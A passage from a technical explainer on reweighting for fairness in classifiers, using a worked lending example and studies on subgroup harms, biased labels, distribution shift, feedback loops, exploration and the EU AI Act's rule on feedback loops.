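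Another reply is that a higher approval rate isn't always good for applicants. Raising B's rate to match A's leaves some people with debt they can't repay, and lowering A's rate keeps a few people out of such debt. Levelling up also reduces accuracy more, because the developer has to change decisions that the classifier is fairly confident about. And if past officials favoured A, reducing A's rate removes an unearned advantage.

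Some philosophers also hold that equality is valuable in itself, even when no one gains from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such justifications and conclude that they seldom apply, partly because developers don't collect the evidence that would support them. Their case is strongest for services such as cancer screening, where a higher detection rate is clearly good and scanning one patient doesn't prevent scanning another, and weaker for loans.

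### Subgroups that the weights never touched

Weights for A and B can leave a smaller subgroup no better off, or worse off. Suppose half of B's applicants are women, women and men are equally creditworthy, and the officers' 60 mistakes fell mostly on women. The classifier can tell all four sets in the table apart.

| Set of 50 applicants in B | Truly creditworthy | Labelled creditworthy |
|---|---|---|
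| Men, promising | 45 | 32 |
| Men, unpromising | 5 | 5 |
| Women, promising | 45 | 3 |
| Women, unpromising | 5 | 0 |

Without weights, the classifier approves only the promising men in B, so it approves 25% of B and 50% of A. Jiang and Nachum's loop then raises the weight of all positive labels in B by the same factor. The classifier approves the unpromising men once this factor reaches 9, and the promising women once it reaches 15.7. After eleven updates the factor is 9.03, so the classifier approves the unpromising men but still rejects the promising women. B's approval rate is now 50%, the same as A's, so the loop stops.

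It has added 5 good loans and 45 bad ones, and it still refuses all 100 women, 50 of whom are creditworthy. Comparing men with women may not reveal this either, because the totals for men and women match exactly if women make up 250 of A's 400 approved applicants.

| Approved | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 of 400 | 150 of 400 | 400 of 800 |
| Group B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
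| Both groups | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in their 2018 paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They proposed checking every subgroup that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define. In their method, one procedure searches for the subgroup with the largest violation while another retrains the classifier to reduce it. The search can be very hard in the worst case, so they use approximate methods. They also give less weight to violations in small subgroups.

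The lender could give the women of B their own multiplier. The loop would then raise it until the classifier approved the promising women, 45 of whom are creditworthy. But that correction would depend on three positive labels, so one more mistake by the officers could change the result.

Weighting can harm people outside the weighted group, as happened in a study of hospital data. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 14,263 orthopaedic patients in Florida would have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery. They considered a model biased if a group's rate was less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times that of a reference group. Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced the bias between neighbourhoods but increased the bias between White and non-White patients.

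Weighting by language created a new bias. Before weighting, the true positive rate for patients who didn't speak English was 0.91 times the rate for English speakers, and the false positive rate was 0.84 times theirs. After weighting, the ratios were 1.35 and 0.29. Only 229 patients didn't speak English, so chance may explain part of the change. Davoudi and colleagues also found that the uncorrected model passed separate checks on sex and language but failed for women who didn't speak English, a group of about 120.

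Wang and colleagues checked combinations of race with age and with ethnicity, and reported that all three corrections narrowed the gaps in false positive rates. But a false positive rate can fall simply because the model flags fewer members of a group, so a check on subgroups also needs the true positive rates.

### When the test labels share the bias

All these checks compare predictions with labels, so biased test labels distort them. Measured against the officers' records, the lender's weighted classifier has a false positive rate of 40% for B and 10% for A, which looks like strong favouritism towards B.

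A developer can check how many wrong labels would change that conclusion. The table is based on the assumption that the officers missed creditworthy people at the same rate in both halves of B.

| Wrong labels among B's 160 negatives | False positive rate for B, weighted classifier | Mistakes about B, weighted classifier | Mistakes about B, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 68 | 40 |
| 20 | 33% | 52 | 60 |
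| 40 | 23% | 36 | 80 |
| 60 | 10% | 20 | 100 |

The weighted classifier makes fewer mistakes about B if at least 16 of the 160 negative labels are wrong. This is a much weaker condition than the equal base rates that justify the weights in theory. If a default costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good customer, the weights reduce the lender's costs only if at least 53 labels are wrong. The earlier recheck of 40 files put the number of wrong labels between about 36 and 84, so the weights help if the two mistakes cost the same, but may not if a default costs five times as much.

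Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell proposed a sensitivity analysis of this kind in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They studied predictions of reoffending, where the data record arrests, not offences. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can seem fair when judged on arrests but be unfair when judged on offences. In their experiments on two criminal justice datasets, even a small bias in the labels could cast doubt on conclusions about a model's fairness.

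The analysis gives a range instead of a single figure. If the range is too wide to support a decision, the developer needs better labels for at least a sample of the test set. The sample should include people the classifier now approves despite a negative record, since these are the decisions in dispute. For the lender, these people are the 64 in B's promising half.

### Another place or another year

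A classifier that closes the gap among its test applicants may not close it elsewhere. Suppose the lender uses its weighted classifier in a second town, where only 20% of B's applicants have promising features. As before, 90% of applicants with promising features are creditworthy, and 10% of the others are. Among 100 applicants from B, the promising set then has 18 creditworthy people and the other set has 8. The classifier approves 20% of B, and its true positive rate for B is 18 out of 26, or 69%. If A's applicants are the same as before, their rates are still 50% and 90%, so the change in B's applicants alone has reopened both gaps.

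In their 2021 paper *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues built new prediction tasks from US Census Bureau surveys that cover every state and several years. Classifiers that met a fairness criterion in the state where they were trained often failed to meet it in other states. The paper also shows that results on the old Adult data depend on its income cut-off of 50,000 dollars, which is a reason to be cautious about methods tested mainly on Adult.

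The opioid data suggest that the right size of correction can change quickly. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with new models on records from 2020 to 2023. The table gives the larger of the true and false positive rate gaps, in percentage points, for boosted trees that predict early dropout.

| Groups compared | 2015–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| Ethnicity | 17.1 | 4.7 |
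| Age | 14.5 | 4.7 |

Weights that suited the earlier records would probably have overcorrected the later ones. The researchers didn't measure this directly because they retrained their models for the new period. A developer can measure it by training on older records, freezing both the classifier and the weights, and testing on the most recent year. More data from the same town and year reduces overfitting, but it doesn't prepare the classifier for a different population.

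### Weights compared with separate cut-offs

The main alternative to reweighting is to give each group its own cut-off after training. This is simpler, since the weights also work by moving each group's cut-off. The developer can pick the target rate, leave group A's cut-off alone and adjust group B's later without retraining.

If the goal is equal miss rates, cut-offs can target those rates directly, which the fixed weights don't. Ionescu and colleagues suggest cut-offs for this reason but didn't test them.

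Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a second task, predicting which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. The results are again for boosted trees.

| Method | True positive rate: White, Black | False positive rate: White, Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.4%, 52.9% | 11.6%, 26.6% | 65.9% |
| Fixed weights | 31.8%, 39.7% | 13.0%, 18.0% | 65.8% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 32.7%, 33.5% | 13.6%, 14.4% | 65.7% |
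| Separate cut-offs | 62.3%, 62.8% | 37.3%, 37.8% | 62.6% |

The cut-offs left the smallest gaps and reduced accuracy the most, by 3.2 points. But they also flagged nearly half of each group, whereas the uncorrected model flagged about 18% of White patients and 38% of Black patients. The comparison therefore mixes a change in the gap between the groups with a change in how many people the model flags. A fair test would hold the number of flags constant. On the dropout task, where the fixed weights and the cut-offs flagged similar numbers, their results were close.

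Cut-offs worked badly with neural networks. On the dropout task, they left a gap of 19.9 points between Black and White patients' false positive rates, compared with 28.3 points without correction and about 4 with the weights. On the retention task, they left older patients with a false positive rate 37 points higher than younger patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks' scores bunched near 0 and 1, so moving a cut-off changed few decisions.

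For other models, cut-offs are still the first thing to try, unless the law or the available data rule out using group membership when making decisions. Weights can help in that case. They can also help when the model is too simple to serve both groups, because they can change which features the model relies on, while a cut-off can't change the order in which the model ranks people. Neither method avoids the problem of biased labels.

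### What to report

A developer who publishes or deploys a reweighted classifier should report the following:

1. The decision that each prediction leads to, who benefits from a positive one, and whether places are limited.
2. Each group's size, its number of positive labels, and its approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, with and without the weights. The gap alone is not enough.
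3. The extra missed cases and false alarms for every 10,000 members of each group.
4. The share of any narrowing that comes from one group's loss.
5. The same rates for combinations of attributes, and for groups that the weights ignored, with the number of people behind each rate.
6. The range of results over several random splits of the data.
7. The source of the test labels, and the number of wrong labels that would reverse the conclusion.
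8. Results on a later year and in another place, with the classifier and the weights frozen.
9. Results for the unweighted model with separate cut-offs, at the same overall number of positive predictions.

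## Retraining on data the model has shaped

The lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans, a problem known as selective labels. Once it uses the classifier to decide who gets loans, the classifier also affects which outcomes the lender sees. If the lender retrains on those outcomes and recomputes the weights from them, it creates a feedback loop in which the classifier shapes its own future training data.

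### When nobody in B gets a loan

Suppose 1,000 new applicants arrive with the same make-up as before, and the lender uses the classifier it trained without weights. It makes 400 loans, all to A's promising half, of which 360 are repaid. It learns nothing about B. Kamiran and Calders' weight for B's positive labels is now

(0 × 360) / (400 × 0)

which is undefined. A small constant in the denominator would make the formula run, but there would still be no examples for the weight to multiply.

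Adding the new outcomes to the old records makes the formula work again but distorts the weights. A's new records come only from people the model approved, 90% of whom repay, so A's share of positive labels rises from 50% to 63%. This raises the ratio of the weight on B's positive labels to the weight on its negative ones from 3.14 to 5.33, although nothing about B has changed. In the variant where B's features are less informative, the increase is enough to make the classifier also approve B's unpromising half, where 60 of the 100 applicants are not creditworthy.

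If the lender instead uses the weighted classifier from the start, it makes 100 loans to B's promising half, and the outcomes of those loans show which of the two accounts of the officers is true.

| | If B's labels are biased | If B's labels are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| B's 100 loans | 90 repaid, 10 defaults | 36 repaid, 64 defaults |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights on the new outcomes | 1 for every example | 2.2 for B's positive labels, 0.33 for its negative ones |
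| Next decision on that half, without weights | Approve | Refuse |
| Next decision on that half, with the new weights | Approve | Approve |

If the labels were biased, one year of correction removes the need for it. If they were accurate, the lender now has good evidence that the weights were a mistake, but recomputing the weights overrides that evidence. The formula treats the 64 defaults as another gap to close, so the lender makes the same bad loans again the next year. A lender that retrains on outcomes should check B's unweighted repayment rate before computing new weights.

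### Patrols that confirm themselves

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then record the crimes they discover there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop for two neighbourhoods as an urn of red and black balls. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour decides which neighbourhood the officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

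If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random value, and the starting records alone determine how likely each value is. If the records start with one crime in each neighbourhood, every long-run split is equally likely. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, a proportionate split would be about 48 to 52, but the model ends up sending the officer to the second neighbourhood every day.

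The correction discards some of the records. Suppose 90% of 1,000 visits go to the first neighbourhood and both have a crime rate of 10%, so the officer records 90 crimes there and 10 in the other. Ensign and colleagues keep each record with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of the visits. They keep 10% of the 90 records and 90% of the 10, which leaves 9 from each. Weighting each record by one divided by the probability of the visit that produced it makes the same correction. The weighted counts are then 90 / 0.9 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100.

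Residents also report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, which weakens the loop but doesn't stop it. The researchers tested two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. At those rates, the busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn used only discovered crimes, it sent every patrol to the busier area. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives that area about 60%. If the same area is compared with a quieter one, it gets 66% when it should get 61%.

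The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used at the time. Its predictions fluctuated wildly and missed the correct split, but came close on average once the researchers filtered its input records. They left the software unchanged, so a police force could apply the filter without the vendor's help.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime and residents report it at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues call generous. It also requires every neighbourhood to have some chance of a visit. The lender's unweighted classifier gives B no chance of a loan, so the weight would be one divided by zero.

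### Groups that leave

In lending, the model decides who enters the data. In services such as speech recognition, users decide, and those the model serves badly may stop using it. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with one rule for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's members who stay falls as the group's loss rises. A group that shrinks has less influence on the average loss, so the next model serves it worse and more of its members leave.

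Their simplest example has two groups of equal size. The service outputs one number for everyone, while one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. The loss is the squared distance from what the user wants, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). Training sets the output to the average of what users want, 0, which treats both groups equally. But if chance makes one group slightly larger, the output moves towards it. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about 10% a round under their rule, doubling every seven rounds. It keeps growing until the output suits only one group.

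Whether an equal start lasts depends on how much better the model can serve one group by serving the other worse, and on how strongly people react to bad service. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition that compares the two. In this example the first quantity is 4, above the limit of about 3.4 set by the second, so the equal state is unstable.

In a simulated classification task, each of two groups started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 new ones a round. A single rule could serve both groups well, but after 500 rounds almost all the data came from one of them. Training instead with a robust loss, which gives more weight to people the model serves badly, kept accuracy for both groups at about 80%.

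A fairness constraint helps only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that if people leave because of the model's errors, equalising the groups' losses keeps their shares stable. Constraints on other quantities can let one group shrink, even if the model passes its fairness test in every round. For example, equalising approval rates does not stop a group from leaving because of wrong decisions.

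### Loans that lower credit scores

A loan also changes the person who receives it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to a group's average credit score after one round of lending. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. Someone with a chance ρ of repaying can expect a change of

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

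which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at ρ = 80%. Left to itself, it lends only to people whose scores should rise. A fairness constraint that makes it lend more to a disadvantaged group first reaches people between 67% and 80%, who benefit, and then people below 67%, whose scores will probably fall.

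The study used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population and White borrowers as 82%. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When it lost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered their average score, because the bank lent so cautiously.

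The harm is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small. To equalise approval rates, the bank can lend more to the small group or less to the large one, and the second option costs more because it means refusing many profitable customers. Equal opportunity can also push lending too far, and in some cases it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank with no constraint would.

The same point values applied to the lender's applicants give these changes in average score:

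| Group | No weights | Weights, if B's labels are biased | Weights, if B's labels are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +26 | +26 | +26 |
| B | 0 | +26 | −35 |

Without weights, the gap between the groups widens by 26 points a year because only A gets the chance to build a credit history. With weights and accurate labels, it widens by 61 points a year. The next year's applicants from B then really are riskier, and a formula that responds to the gap will apply a stronger correction.

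Liu and colleagues also analyse banks that underestimate a disadvantaged group's scores and so lend it too little. A fairness constraint then has more room to help the group before it does harm. The weights help B in the biased-label story for the same reason. They suggest that a bank could instead maximise the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit, but this requires a good estimate of how loans affect people. Their model covers a single round and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

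### Models that learn from earlier models

Some developers use one model's predictions as the next model's labels. If the lender did this with its unweighted classifier, all 200 new applicants from B would be labeled negative, again leaving no positive examples to weight. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot followed this process over many generations of image classifiers in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024). Each generation trained on images from one generative model, with labels from the previous classifier.

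The experiments ran for 40 generations on each of two datasets of digit pictures, which were coloured to create two artificial groups. They ran for between 5 and 10 generations on two datasets of face photographs.

| Dataset | Task | What happened without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Is the digit below 5? | Accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the fairness gaps widened |
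| ColoredSVHN | Is the digit below 5? | Accuracy fell by 10–15%, and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps each grew by about 0.2 |
| FairFace | Gender, with groups by race and age | Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations, and the equalized odds gap grew by 0.2 |
| CelebA | Attractiveness, with groups by gender | Accuracy was close to chance from the start, because the generative model misrepresented the original photographs |

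When the researchers tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the equalized odds gap was close to zero. A developer who takes test labels from the same retraining loop would therefore see no problem in any generation.

In a second set of experiments, each generative model also trained on the previous one's images. The images became useless for training by about generation 15 on ColoredMNIST and generation 5 on ColoredSVHN, and between generations 1 and 5 on the faces. On CelebA, the smaller group eventually disappeared from the images. Replacing half of the training data with real data slowed the decline considerably.

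The STAR correction is a form of reweighting by sampling. For each training batch, it draws a pool of examples, usually 25% larger than the batch, and uses a model to estimate each example's group and label. It then tries to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label. If a combination has too few examples, STAR fills the remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.

With chained classifiers, STAR reduced the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps on three of the datasets. On ColoredMNIST, though, the equalized odds gap, which depends on possibly biased labels, began to grow after generation 15 while the parity gap kept shrinking. The parity gap there stayed between roughly 0.3 and 0.4 with or without STAR, so STAR reduced it by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, STAR did not improve fairness because the generative model produced too few usable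 images of people who were not White.

When the generative models were chained too, applying STAR to them preserved the balance of groups better than applying it to the classifiers, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. STAR can also backfire, because repeatedly sampling the few examples from a small group exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling.

The lender's example shows why the size of the pool matters. With a batch of 100, a pool of 125 would contain about 5 positive examples from B and 20 negative ones. Both counts are below the quota of 25, so STAR would take all of these examples, and the ratio that makes the classifier refuse B would stay the same. The pool would have to be about three times the size of the batch before the classifier approved B's promising half.

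Language models show a related pattern. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned language models on synthetic text based on a dataset of biographies. Demographic disparities grew well before the usual signs of declining model quality appeared, even while the models were getting better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when each model trained on its own output. Developers therefore can't rely on general quality measures to detect growing bias.

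### Loops that converge and loops that widen the gap

| Loop | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Lender, biased labels, weights from the start | B's repayments confirm the decisions, and the weights go to 1 |
| Lender, no weights, retrained on repayments | B never gets a loan |
| Lender, accurate labels, weights recomputed every year | The same bad loans each year, and B's scores fall |
| Patrols, raw records | Every patrol goes to one neighbourhood |
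| Patrols, records weighted by the chance of a visit | Patrols match the crime rates |
| Service that minimises average loss, with users free to leave | One group can take over the data |
| Classifiers trained on earlier classifiers' labels | Accuracy falls and the gaps grow |

Convergence depends mainly on where the new labels come from. In the two loops that work, the labels record real events (a repayment, a crime) rather than the model's output, and they keep arriving from every group. The patrol loop also has to correct for how often officers visit each neighbourhood, because without that correction even accurate labels lead to the wrong answer.

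The third row meets these conditions but still goes wrong, because its target of equal approval rates contradicts the outcomes when the groups aren't equally creditworthy, and new data can't fix that. Unlike this failure, the oscillation that a large step size causes occurs during training, so the lender can detect and fix it before anyone gets a loan.

### Approving some applicants to learn

The remedy for missing outcomes is exploration, which means approving some people the model would refuse and observing what happens. A few approvals can be enough. Suppose the lender gave loans to ten random members of B's promising half. If the labels were biased, there would be a 99% chance that at least seven would repay, and the lender would expect one default. If the labels were accurate, that chance would be 3%, and the lender would expect six defaults.

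Exploration also makes it possible to weight by probability again. If the lender approves a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each of those loans gets a weight of 10 because it represents ten such applicants. Without these weights, people the model already favours would dominate the data.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, prove that a decision-maker who learns only from approved applicants will always overestimate the scores typical of each kind of applicant, since it never sees the low ones. Random exploration removes this bias in the long run but may mean lending to people with very poor prospects. Their method sets a lower limit on how far below the cut-off to go:

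1. Approve everyone above the current cut-off.
2. Approve people between the lower limit and the cut-off with a small probability, and nobody below the limit.
3. Set the limit so that, according to current estimates, the median score of unqualified people in that range sits at a chosen reference point.
4. Compare the median that the new outcomes show with the reference point, and move the estimate to match.

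Suppose the cut-off is 560, the estimated median for unqualified people is 500 and the distribution is symmetric. The limit is then 440. If the defaulters between 440 and 560 have a median of 480, the lender lowers its estimate to 480, which also changes the next cut-off.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the score distributions have a single peak, exploration never stops entirely and the cut-off stays between the reference points for unqualified and qualified people. In their simulations, random exploration removed the bias faster and led to fewer mistakes overall. Bounded exploration was better when they gave more weight to mistakes about people further below the cut-off.

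The method needs data on many people. On the Adult census data, it did not fully correct the estimate for high earners who were not White, because the dataset contained only 1,080 of them. It also assumes that only one parameter of each distribution is unknown and that a single score can summarise each person. A fairness constraint that lowers a group's cut-off narrows the range left to explore, so the estimates for that group improve more slowly.

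*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) extends the method with cheaper actions that give less certain information. For example, a lender might offer a small loan, which would also limit the harm to a borrower who defaults.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the losses from exploration differently, by capping the share of approved people who turn out to be unqualified. Their method separates applicants who are similar to people with enough known outcomes from everyone else. For the first group, it trains a classifier on outcomes reweighted to undo the effect of past decisions, under a cap slightly stricter than the overall one. It uses the remaining allowance to approve some of the others. Once enough outcomes are known for a type of applicant in the second group, the classifier is used for them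 too.

Of the lender's 400 loans to A, 40 default, or 10%. With a 15% cap on the overall default rate, the lender could make 23 exploratory loans to B each year and stay within the cap even if all of them defaulted. Keswani and colleagues prove that the method meets the cap on average and that its decisions approach those of the best classifier that also meets it. On the Adult and German credit data, the method raised the true positive rate of every group with a small loss of overall performance. They assume that the lender's past decisions already met the cap, so a lender with too many defaults would have to reduce them first.

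Exploration raises an ethical problem because the lender makes some loans that it expects to go badly, and a default harms the borrower as well as the bank. Yang and colleagues note that their exploration could also affect some groups more than others. Exploration is easiest to justify when the lender has reason to doubt its records, such as errors found by rechecking a sample of files, and can keep the loans small.

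### Keeping some data out of the loop

The lender can also protect a set of reference data that no model has influenced. It could keep the original applications with the labels that reviewers corrected, and each year add a small random sample of applicants whom it approves regardless of the model's predictions. It should use this set only to measure the gap and test new models. Wyllie and colleagues' experiment with half real data suggests that even a partial supply of such data slows the decline.

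The set needs regular additions because populations change, as they did in the opioid treatment records. For every other record, the lender should store the version of the model that made the decision, the applicant's probability of approval at the time and the source of the label. Without the probability, nobody can compute the right weight later.

### Evidence from real systems

Most of the evidence on these loops comes from mathematical models and simulations. Ensign and colleagues used real police records but simulated the patrols and the crimes. Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed how much a loan changes them. Wyllie and colleagues used image datasets, and the studies of exploration replayed old datasets as if people were arriving one by one.

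Hashimoto and colleagues came closer to a live test by collecting 1,000 responses from online workers, who typed tweets in African-American or Standard American English with the help of autocomplete. Under the robust loss, the median share of the minority group who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. But they simulated the later rounds because running them with real users would have cost too much. None of these studies followed a reweighted classifier through several rounds of retraining on real people's loans, jobs or treatment.

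The US government's "redlining" maps of the 1930s, which Wyllie and colleagues cite, offer some historical support for this mechanism. The maps rated Black and Jewish neighbourhoods lower, and banks and officials probably used them to decide where to lend, which held back home ownership there. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast it works in a modern automated system, or how much reweighting speeds it up or slows it down.

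### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The rule applies from 2 December 2027, as do the Act's other duties on credit scoring and recruitment systems. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

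The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a lender could choose exploration, probability weights or reference data. It is less clear whether it covers a lender that retrains offline once a year and then releases a fixed model, since that model doesn't learn while in use. The risk is the same either way, because the new model still trains on the outcomes of the old one's decisions.
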